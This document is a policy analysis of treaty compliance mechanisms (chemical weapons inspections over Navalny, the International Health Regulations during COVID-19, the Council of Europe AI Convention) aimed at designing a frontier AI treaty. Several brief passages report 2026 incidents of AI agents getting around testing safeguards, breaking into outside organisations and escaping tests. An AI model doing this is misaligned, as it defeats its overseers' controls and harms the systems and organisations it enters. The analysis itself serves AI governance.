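The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight on 20 August 2020. Two days later he was in a Berlin hospital, and German experts soon identified a Novichok nerve agent. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that an OPCW team then collected samples from him in Germany and that laboratories confirmed the finding.

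Russia was the first to use Article IX. On 23 September 2020 it asked Germany to provide its test results and samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. It also discussed a visit with the OPCW but would not accept the organisation's terms.

On 5 October 2021, 45 states asked Russia what it had done to investigate Alexei Navalny's poisoning and why it could not accept the standard terms for a visit. Russia replied two days later with more than 230 pages, mostly existing official correspondence, and its own questions for France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the OPCW. Germany said the pages contained no answers. France replied that a credible inquiry was "above all the responsibility of the Russian Federation" (quoted in Meduza, *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's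 poisoning*, 2021). By the parties' annual conference later that year, each side had said it was dissatisfied with the other's answers (The Trench, *OPCW*). In March 2026, the European Union was still waiting for a credible response about the 2020 poisoning (European Union, 2026).

By then there was a second case, that of Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Reuters' *Russia tells European nations who accuse it of poisoning Navalny* (2026) reports that Russia demanded their data. Russia also argued that the toxin fell outside the OPCW's remit, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026).

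On 5 March the five governments sent Russia a question through the Council, which forwarded it the same day. Russia replied on 13 March, two days before the deadline (OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)). The Council then decided to "remain seized of the matter", meaning that it kept the subject on its agenda (OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026)). France wrote again on 4 May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026)). In July Russia's representative insisted that Russia had given all its clarifications on time (RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026)).

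Article IX gives a state ten days to reply to another government's request for clarification. The reply must be sufficient, but only the government that asked decides whether it is. If dissatisfied, that government can ask again, call a meeting or request an inspection. Human rights and criminal courts, by contrast, have judges who can reject a state's account of what it has done. Without such a judge, a deadline leads to a prompt reply, but not necessarily a sufficient one.

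### National investigations in Sudan and Ukraine

A dispute over alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan comes closer to a domestic-first arrangement, though not by design. In July 2025 the Council noted requests from Chad, Mauritania and Benin for clarification from Sudan, and Sudan's replies. Other governments then waited for a Sudanese national investigation. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called for its findings "without further delay". In October, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* still asked Sudan to complete the investigation. Britain repeated the request in November, sixteen months after the Council had noted the first questions. Article IX doesn't require a national investigation, so it sets no deadline for completing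 one.

Ukraine also investigated first, but as the country where the alleged attacks took place. In November 2026 it published a national report concluding that Russian forces had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the OPCW's staff confirmed that the report's methods met the OPCW's standards. Britain now wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. Russia calls the allegations groundless and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

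Ukraine had strong reasons to investigate thoroughly, while Sudan's government was asked to examine allegations about a war in its own country. A frontier AI treaty could address this difference by giving a state attacked by a foreign model its own right to investigate, with international help, while the developer's host state also investigates.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

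The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997. Nor had any party requested an "investigation of alleged use", a related procedure for suspected attacks. Meduza's explainer *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* (early 2026) also says states had never used the inspection procedure. The disputes over Russia, Ukraine and Sudan continued into late November with no sign of a first request.

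One explanation for the lack of requests is that cheating is riskier if any government can send inspectors anywhere, so there may have been little to inspect. Some countries may have considered a weapons programme and decided against it for this reason, though nobody could count them. But deterrence doesn't explain why governments that were sure another country was cheating didn't request an inspection. In March 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (Korczynski, 2026) accused Russia of running two illegal chemical weapons programmes and called the situation "simply unbearable", but Germany asked only for clarification.

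Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation. A government that demands access to a rival's laboratory must expect a demand for access to its own, and may worry about exposing military or commercial secrets even with managed access. The evidence is indirect, but the Navalny exchanges fit this explanation, since Russia responded to questions with questions of its own. It later sent Germany and others further requests under Article IX about Ukraine, and complained that it had received no answer (Mail.ru's *Запад не хочет реагировать на запрос РФ о химических инцидентах на Украине*). Article IX also creates a smaller risk for the accuser, because after an inspection the Council considers whether the request was abusive and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

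Governments may also fear that inspectors would find nothing. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection over Navalny's death was unlikely to produce meaningful results. He said the epibatidine probably came from an ordinary chemical laboratory, and someone could easily remove the traces before a team arrived. The accusers would also need to know which laboratory to name. If they named the wrong one, or the right one too late, Russia could present a clean report as proof of its innocence. Fear of an inconclusive result seems the best of the three explanations for this case.

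Ad hoc missions gave states an easier option than challenge inspections. The OPCW lists such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, carried out under other parts of the Convention or decisions of its governing bodies. Germany invited a team to take samples from a patient in Berlin, so nobody had to compel Russia to grant access. The team could identify the poison but not who had made it.

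Even this option can be slow. The OPCW set up special teams to investigate attacks in Syria, and in January 2026 one of them reported on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, more than nine years earlier. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called a challenge inspection there "uncharted territory".

A successful inspection might also achieve little. The parties could suspend some of a violator's rights or refer the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia's main loss at the OPCW so far has been its Executive Council seat, in 2023. In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank,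 wanted the accusers to do more, first by asking OPCW experts to verify their claims and then by pushing for an investigation inside Russia.

The OPCW continues to train for challenge inspections, although no state has ever requested one. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised reconnaissance and sampling in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Governments have prepared less well. Of the 193 parties, 51 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors by the end of May 2025, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies a team could use. Twenty had not responded about visas or had given incomplete information. Visa problems could delay a team even though the treaty promises inspections "anywhere without delay".

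An AI treaty that relied on governments to accuse each other would face most of these problems, and some drafts include challenge inspections. IAEA special inspections are also rare, but the agency can request one itself, so no rival government has to make the accusation. An AI body could have a similar power, or a duty to inspect after certain events, such as a model's escape from a test.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

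The Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins, leaves far more to governments. Each party must take national measures to enforce the ban at home, but the treaty has no standing inspectorate or routine inspections to check whether those measures work. A government that suspects a breach can submit a complaint with its evidence to the UN Security Council, which can decide to investigate. Meduza notes that the treaty provides no other means of enforcement, and that Russia could veto any resolution against itself and still see the accusers' evidence. This may explain why the five governments relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention when they asked Russia about a toxin that both treaties arguably cover.

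## Disease outbreaks and the International Health Regulations

An infected passenger can carry a new virus to another continent in a day, so the International Health Regulations (IHR) give a state hours rather than months to deal with an outbreak alone. They bind almost every country and set out what a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, about a disease that might spread abroad. They come closer to a domestic-first rule for emergencies than the nuclear or chemical treaties do. WHO must consult the state before acting on a report from anyone else, but it can eventually issue a warning without the state's consent.

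The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the present rules in 2005 after the previous version had failed. That version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO relied on governments to report their own outbreaks. The first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003.

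### From the first alert to a declared emergency

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), national officials should assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. They ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

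If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must report smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza without going through the questions. If a hospital's alert reaches the capital at noon on Monday, officials should finish their assessment by noon on Wednesday and tell WHO by noon on Thursday.

Article 6 requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, but the 48-hour limit on the assessment itself appears only in an annex on the capacities each country should have. A government can therefore delay notification by prolonging its assessment, without clearly breaking Article 6.

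WHO can also use reports from doctors, newspapers or other governments. Under Article 9, WHO must consult the state where the outbreak is reportedly happening and try to verify the reports with it before acting on them. Under Article 10, the state then has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever information it has. WHO only has to attempt verification, so a government cannot block action indefinitely by staying silent.

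WHO must also offer to help the state assess the danger. If the state refuses, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk is great enough, after taking the state's views into account. A government that accepts help in principle and then spends weeks arranging the visit has not refused, so this power does not apply, and Article 10 sets no deadline for the visit.

States get some confidentiality in return for reporting. WHO normally keeps a government's notification from general circulation until, for example, it has confirmed international spread or found that the state's control measures are unlikely to work. The second exception resembles the International Criminal Court's inability test, though a state found unable to control an outbreak loses only confidentiality.

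The last step is a declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's highest alert. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is occurring. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, he seeks advice from a committee of outside experts, hears the state's views and then decides. Neither the state nor the committee can veto his decision. But a declaration leads only to temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. WHO cannot enter a country without permission or penalise one that hides an outbreak.

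### The first 30 days of COVID-19

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs how these rules worked in Wuhan. WHO's member states had asked for the review, and the panel checked its chronology against studies, interviews and WHO's internal correspondence. The panel said it did not set out to assign blame.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia in December 2019, and on 24 December they sent a sample to a private laboratory. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had seen the media reports, emailed WHO asking for more information. A machine translation of the article appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks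 outbreaks, where WHO's monitoring system detected it. WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission describing 27 cases.

None of the three was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The provision for outside reports therefore worked as its drafters had intended after SARS, and WHO knew about the outbreak within a day of the alert to hospitals.

WHO's regional office asked China for more information on 1 January 2020 and requested verification under Article 10 on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed WHO about the first 44 cases that day. This met the 24-hour limit if the limit ran from the 3 January request, but was about a day late if it ran from the 1 January request. WHO posted about the cases on Twitter on 4 January and officially alerted all governments on 5 January.

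Scientists moved faster than officials. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome of the virus by 2 January. A Shanghai laboratory submitted its sequence on 5 January to a public database, which did not release it until 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 15 January, WHO and China agreed on a visit to Wuhan. The WHO team arrived on 20 January, the same day Chinese experts said on national television that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan locked down on 23 January, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths.

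WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then travelled to China. After he returned, the committee met again and recommended a declaration. He made it on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

### Which delays came from the rules

The periods below overlap, so they do not add up to the length of the whole delay, and some had more than one cause.

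| Period | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's notices to hospitals until WHO heard of them | 1 | No significant delay |
| WHO's first knowledge until its Article 10 request | 3 | WHO's use of the rules |
| China's briefing until WHO's alert to all governments | 2 | WHO's use of the rules |
| First nearly complete genome until a public sequence | 9 | Chinese practice, and rules that did not mention genetic sequences |
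| WHO's first knowledge until its team reached Wuhan | 20 | No right of entry, and slow Chinese consent |
| First committee meeting until the declaration | 8 | A yes-or-no alarm, and the Director-General's choice to wait |

The longest wait in the table is the most clearly due to the rules. WHO could offer to send a team but could not require China to accept one, and because China never formally refused, WHO's power under Article 10 to act without China's agreement did not clearly apply. Any deadline in the IHR for a site visit would have given WHO a rule to cite by the second week of January.

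It is harder to tell how much the rules contributed to the eight-day wait before the declaration. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The rules required Tedros to consider the committee's advice, but he could have declared an emergency after the committee split. He declared one for mpox in July 2022, although most of that committee's members were against it. Still, the rules made waiting more attractive in January 2020 because they provided no lower level of alert for a threat that was serious but uncertain.

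Two official reviews disagreed about how much to blame the text of the IHR. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021) concluded that the rules were largely sound but that governments and WHO had applied them badly. It said many governments had followed the rules only in part, had not known them well enough or had deliberately ignored them, and WHO had not used all its powers. The committee still wanted an intermediate alert for events that fall short of an emergency. The Independent Panel blamed the text more, concluding that the IHR "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", with their confidentiality requirements, step-by-step verification and emphasis on what governments should not do. It wanted WHO to have the authority to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without a government's approval, and to get short-notice access to the site.

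The committee's argument is stronger about the first five days, because nothing in Article 10 required WHO to wait until 3 January to ask for verification. The panel is more persuasive about the following two weeks, since WHO would have had no right to go to Wuhan even if it had acted more boldly.

The panel also criticised how WHO presented the evidence. WHO warned early on that the virus might spread between people, but it did not tell governments to assume that it did. The panel thought that with a new respiratory disease WHO should have assumed this unless there was specific evidence against it. Such a presumption would reverse the burden of proof while the state has most of the information. A treaty could apply a similar presumption to reports of AI incidents.

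Faster steps in January might still have achieved little. Most governments did not treat the 30 January declaration as a call to act. On 11 March, 41 days later, when countries had reported 118,000 cases, Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic and said he was alarmed by the level of inaction. A procedure can deliver a warning within hours, but the IHR left each government to decide how to respond.

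### The cost of reporting early

A government that reports an outbreak promptly can also be harmed by doing so. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government quickly announced it. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present in Europe. Article 43 of the IHR requires a country that significantly interferes with travel to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but WHO can only ask the country to reconsider.

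Under the 24-hour reporting rule, a state must act quickly against its short-term economic interest and rely on other states not to overreact. Confidential reporting helps for a day or two, until the news leaks. Host states would face the same problem if reporting a fault in a frontier model led other countries to ban it immediately while leaving less honest competitors alone. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting how partners may respond to a prompt report, though governments would be reluctant to give up the option of a ban when they feared for their citizens.

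### Countries' ratings of their own capacity

The IHR require countries to develop core capacities for detecting, assessing and reporting outbreaks, and to report on their progress each year. According to the Independent Panel, countries' self-assessments before the pandemic averaged 64 out of 100 globally. Only two-thirds of countries said they had full legislation and financing for their emergency work.

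Two other measures of preparedness involved outsiders. By the time the panel reported, 98 countries had gone through a voluntary Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts assess a country together with its officials, and researchers had compiled the Global Health Security Index. The panel found that none of these measures predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. When it compared external evaluation scores with countries' reported, age-adjusted death rates in the 50 days after their first death, countries with high scores often did badly. The United States had the highest overall score on the index, but zero for public confidence in government.

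Reported deaths are a poor measure, though, because a country with good surveillance tests widely, finds more of its deaths, and can look worse as a result. Deaths in the first 50 days are also a weak guide to how a country managed over the following two years. The true link between capacity and outcomes may therefore be stronger than the panel's comparison suggests. Even so, the panel's explanation is plausible: the scores mostly measured laws, laboratories and plans, and gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to change course quickly.

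The panel recommended regular drills and simulation exercises, with immediate fixes for whatever failed. Drills would suit a frontier AI treaty better than a questionnaire. An inspector could send a national agency a mock report of an escaped model outside working hours, then measure how long the agency takes to reach the developer and secure the logs. A government could still stage a good performance, but that would be harder than giving itself a score of 64 out of 100 on a questionnaire.

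### The 2024 amendments

Governments began negotiating changes to the IHR in 2022, and several wanted to close the gap in Article 6. The proposals compiled by WHO (2023) include one from India, the United States and New Zealand, and a similar one from Russia and Malaysia. Both would have required a state to assess an event within 48 hours after its National IHR Focal Point, the state's contact office for WHO, received the information. The deadline would then have run from a time that an outsider could check, such as when an email arrived.

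Governments dropped the proposal during the negotiations, and the amended Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduced in 2024, still counts the 24 hours from the state's own assessment. They also did not give WHO the right of access that the panel had wanted, or an earlier stage of alert. Instead they added a later stage, a "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely or likely to do so and that threaten to overwhelm health systems. WHO lists two further changes as important, though neither would have got a team to Wuhan sooner: each country must have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the rules, and a committee of the parties will support implementation.

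The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them in time, so they avoid the years of ratification that opponents of the Swiss nuclear safety amendment had warned about. Most governments had ten months from the official notice to reject them. A few that had rejected this shorter timetable had 18 months, until 19 March 2026 (WHO, 2024).

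The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline for doing so. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the amendments would give WHO undue influence over American health policy. The Trump administration had already announced that the country would leave WHO. The objection is hard to reconcile with the text, because WHO's recommendations remained non-binding and the United States had itself proposed the stricter deadline for assessments. Rejecting the amendments did not by itself free the country from the 24-hour duties in the earlier version of the IHR.

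An opt-out rule brings amendments into force quickly because governments that do nothing are bound. It also lets an important state reject an amendment that binds the others. In a frontier AI treaty with only two or three main host states, rejection by one of them could remove most of the amendment's effect.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) called for a new pandemic treaty and stronger IHR. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, research, and the supply of vaccines and medicines, but leaves the notification rules to the IHR.

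During the negotiations, politicians and campaigners in several countries claimed that the agreement would let WHO impose lockdowns. The negotiators answered with a sovereignty clause, under which nothing in the agreement gives WHO's staff, including the Director-General, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. WHO also cannot require a country to ban or accept travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose a lockdown.

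The clause took little away from WHO, which had never had these powers. Its purpose was mainly political, to let governments tell their parliaments that the fear was unfounded. Unlike a domestic-first clause, it never expires, so WHO cannot order a government to do better, however badly that government handles an outbreak. An AI treaty with the same wording could still require states to report and investigate, but the international body could not order a host state to suspend a dangerous model, even after the state had failed to act.

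The agreement is not yet in force because governments left its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for later. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finalised the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), which reproduces a WHO statement. Negotiators missed their original target, the May 2026 Assembly.

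Negotiators disagree mainly about what a country gets for sharing early. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then share their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, because nobody would know which company had used it. Negotiators also disagree about contracts with companies and the structure of the laboratory networks. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that at the September meeting they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

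Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex at the start of November, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The ninth round began that week and ended without a finished annex. Governments aim to submit it to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until they agree on the annex, neither the agreement's duties nor its sovereignty clause can take legal effect.

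## What governments have accepted for AI so far

The first binding international treaty on AI leaves nearly all the work to national governments and gives nobody the power to act if they fail. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council, the organisation of 46 European states behind the human rights court in Strasbourg, let countries from other continents help negotiate and sign it. Governments have since taken positions specifically on frontier AI, mostly in the last few months of 2026. Some of these go further than the Convention, but none is binding.

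### What the Convention requires

Each party must adopt or maintain laws or other measures that put the Convention's principles into effect, with stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe. The principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Parties must also have a process for identifying and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use "where appropriate". If a government considers certain uses of AI incompatible with those values, it must assess whether to ban or suspend them, but it makes both judgements itself.

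The Convention covers all AI systems and has no special rules for frontier models. Private companies develop nearly all of these models, so the Convention's effect on frontier AI depends largely on how it treats companies. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. Each party must therefore address the risks from private AI, but it decides which measures are appropriate.

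A party also need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

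The national security exemption could cover much of frontier AI. A government might claim it for a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks, and the Convention does not specify who would decide whether the claim is justified. The research exemption is only partial, because parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that have arisen in research. A host state that learned of dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model might therefore have to tell the other parties, although it could argue about when to do so and in how much detail.

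Each party must set up or designate at least one domestic body to oversee compliance, and make sure that it is independent and has enough powers, expertise and resources. The only international body is a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems, exchange information and make recommendations. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies.

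### Who wanted the exemptions

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews and official documents. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, and each insisted on a limit that the other opposed.

The Biden administration would accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors, because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and the administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The Commission wanted the Convention to cover private companies unless a state exempted itself, which was closer to the EU's AI Act. The United States largely prevailed, but the Commission obtained a rule that each party must declare what it will do about companies. Hoxtell notes that this solution spared Washington the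 political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

The two sides swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the Convention to cover it, so that governments with bad human rights records would have to accept limits on their security services to join. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the Convention. The United States eventually gave way. Civil society groups warned that governments would use the exemption to shield abuses, but they won only the wording about respecting international law.

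Governments agreed more readily about research. Civil society groups wanted duties to begin at the design stage, while officials feared that such duties would hold back innovation and argued that the risks to people's rights arise when someone uses a system. That argument is weaker now, because the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests.

Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the meetings, but they had little to contest, and far fewer company representatives attended after the draft of July 2023. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The text was looser because many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty that many countries would join to a stricter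 one with few members.

The EU and the United States, the dominant negotiators, both held back the Convention so that their domestic law could come first. Because the AI Act was still at a critical stage, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. The Americans refused to act before Congress did. The Convention contains no domestic-first clause, but the view that a country should settle its own AI law first shaped much of it. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty will probably meet the same obstacle, because a host state with no national law on frontier models has little it can promise.

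By September 2025, 16 states and the European Union had signed the Convention. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, but not China, which took no part in the negotiations. Signing alone does not bind them to its duties. The Convention comes into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Hoxtell's chronology, which runs to late 2025, records many signatures but no ratifications. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the Union ratify it, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the draft decision. The United States looks unlikely to ratify, since President Trump has rescinded the executive order on AI whose approach Biden's negotiators followed.

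### National action with no fallback

The five questions for reading a domestic-first clause bring out what the Convention lacks:

| Question | Answer in the Convention |
|---|---|
| What must the state do first? | Adopt "appropriate" measures and set up an independent oversight body |
| Who judges whether it is enough? | The national oversight body, though the Conference can make recommendations |
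| By when? | No deadline for the measures, and two years for the first report |
| What may the international body do meanwhile? | Discuss and recommend |
| What follows if the state fails? | Negotiation, or another peaceful method that both sides choose |

The Convention doesn't provide for international action when a state fails to act, so a state that does nothing loses only some standing with its peers. If a party's oversight body had no technical staff, other governments could raise the matter at the Conference, much as they could have asked about Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. The Conference could not restrict a country's participation for neglecting AI risks, because it can do so only after the Council has expelled the country, or broken off relations with it, over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law.

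People in Europe can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights, under the older human rights convention, if their government fails to protect their rights against an AI system and they have exhausted their national remedies. Hoxtell reports that the Court could consult the drafters' explanatory report on the AI Convention when it interprets the text. But nobody can bring such a case against the United States or Japan, and a ruling on one applicant's rights, years after the event, would do little to contain a runaway model.

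Adding a fallback power to the AI Convention by amendment would be hard, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Convention has no opt-out rule like the one in the International Health Regulations. A separate protocol would be easier, since the preamble describes the Convention as a framework that further instruments may supplement. Willing states could in principle negotiate a protocol on frontier AI, with inspections and deadlines, while the rest kept the existing text, but it would achieve little without the main host states.

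### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission made a more ambitious proposal on 21 September 2026, in a statement led by Norway and Finland. The text, in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It makes three requests:

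1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
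3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is addressed to companies, but it would require national law because only a government can make testing mandatory. The Call does not specify whether the evaluators would answer to a national authority, an international one or neither. The second request resembles the reporting duties in the International Health Regulations, but it has no deadlines.

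The third request differs most from a domestic-first clause. The proposed institution could convene governments as soon as a model crossed a capability threshold, before the host state had investigated and without any finding that the state had failed. International involvement would begin earlier than under a domestic-first clause, but might amount to no more than a meeting. The Call does not mention either inspections without the host state's consent or a power to stop a model. "Enable verification" could mean a corps of inspectors, or only shared testing methods that governments could use if they wished.

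The list of 21 September has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The other countries represented are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse. No leader from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India was on the original list.

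Most of these countries, like most EU members, depend on imported frontier models, so the Call is weak evidence of what the main host states would accept. Canada's signature is still notable because Canada helped the United States keep binding duties off private companies in the Council of Europe talks, yet two years later its prime minister was asking for mandatory tests. The incidents of 2026 may have changed Canadian thinking, but a non-binding statement is also much easier to sign than a treaty.

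The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a "global dialogue" on governance. In September 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described both as recently announced. Both are for advice and discussion. Either would need new powers to verify what companies do, and those powers would require the agreement of at least some host states.

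### The United States and its partners

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same remarks, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and needed careful watching. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Transformer quotes, his administration supported cooperation among like-minded nations but objected that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

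At home the administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a legally non-binding White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

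The accord raises a difficulty for any domestic-first clause. Suppose a treaty gave the United States 30 days to deal with a dangerous model, and the government replied that the company's own auditor was looking into it. The company would then have acted first, the government second, and the international body third. Even if the auditor were excellent, the government would have done nothing itself and might have no power to act on the findings. A treaty would need to specify whether a state can meet its duty through companies' voluntary promises, and it probably should not allow this unless a public authority can compel the company to cooperate.

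Some American politicians want much stricter rules. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, also called for national legislation, asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

The United States is more willing to share responsibility for protecting the technology from rivals. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

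The signatories agreed on a definition of the sensitive technologies they need to protect. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It includes software and knowledge, so it could presumably cover a stolen model. It less clearly covers a model that escaped by itself.

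The Declaration, part of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Each government therefore keeps its own rules and helps the others enforce theirs. The Declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. The last could take up model safety, but the Declaration's main purpose is to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, which is a separate issue from its safe use by those permitted to have it.

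Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Declaration and the Call for Control. They evidently see no conflict between an American-led supply-chain group and a possible UN safety institution. The Emirates is also unusual among the Call's signatories because it is building a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United States and could become a second host state for American models.

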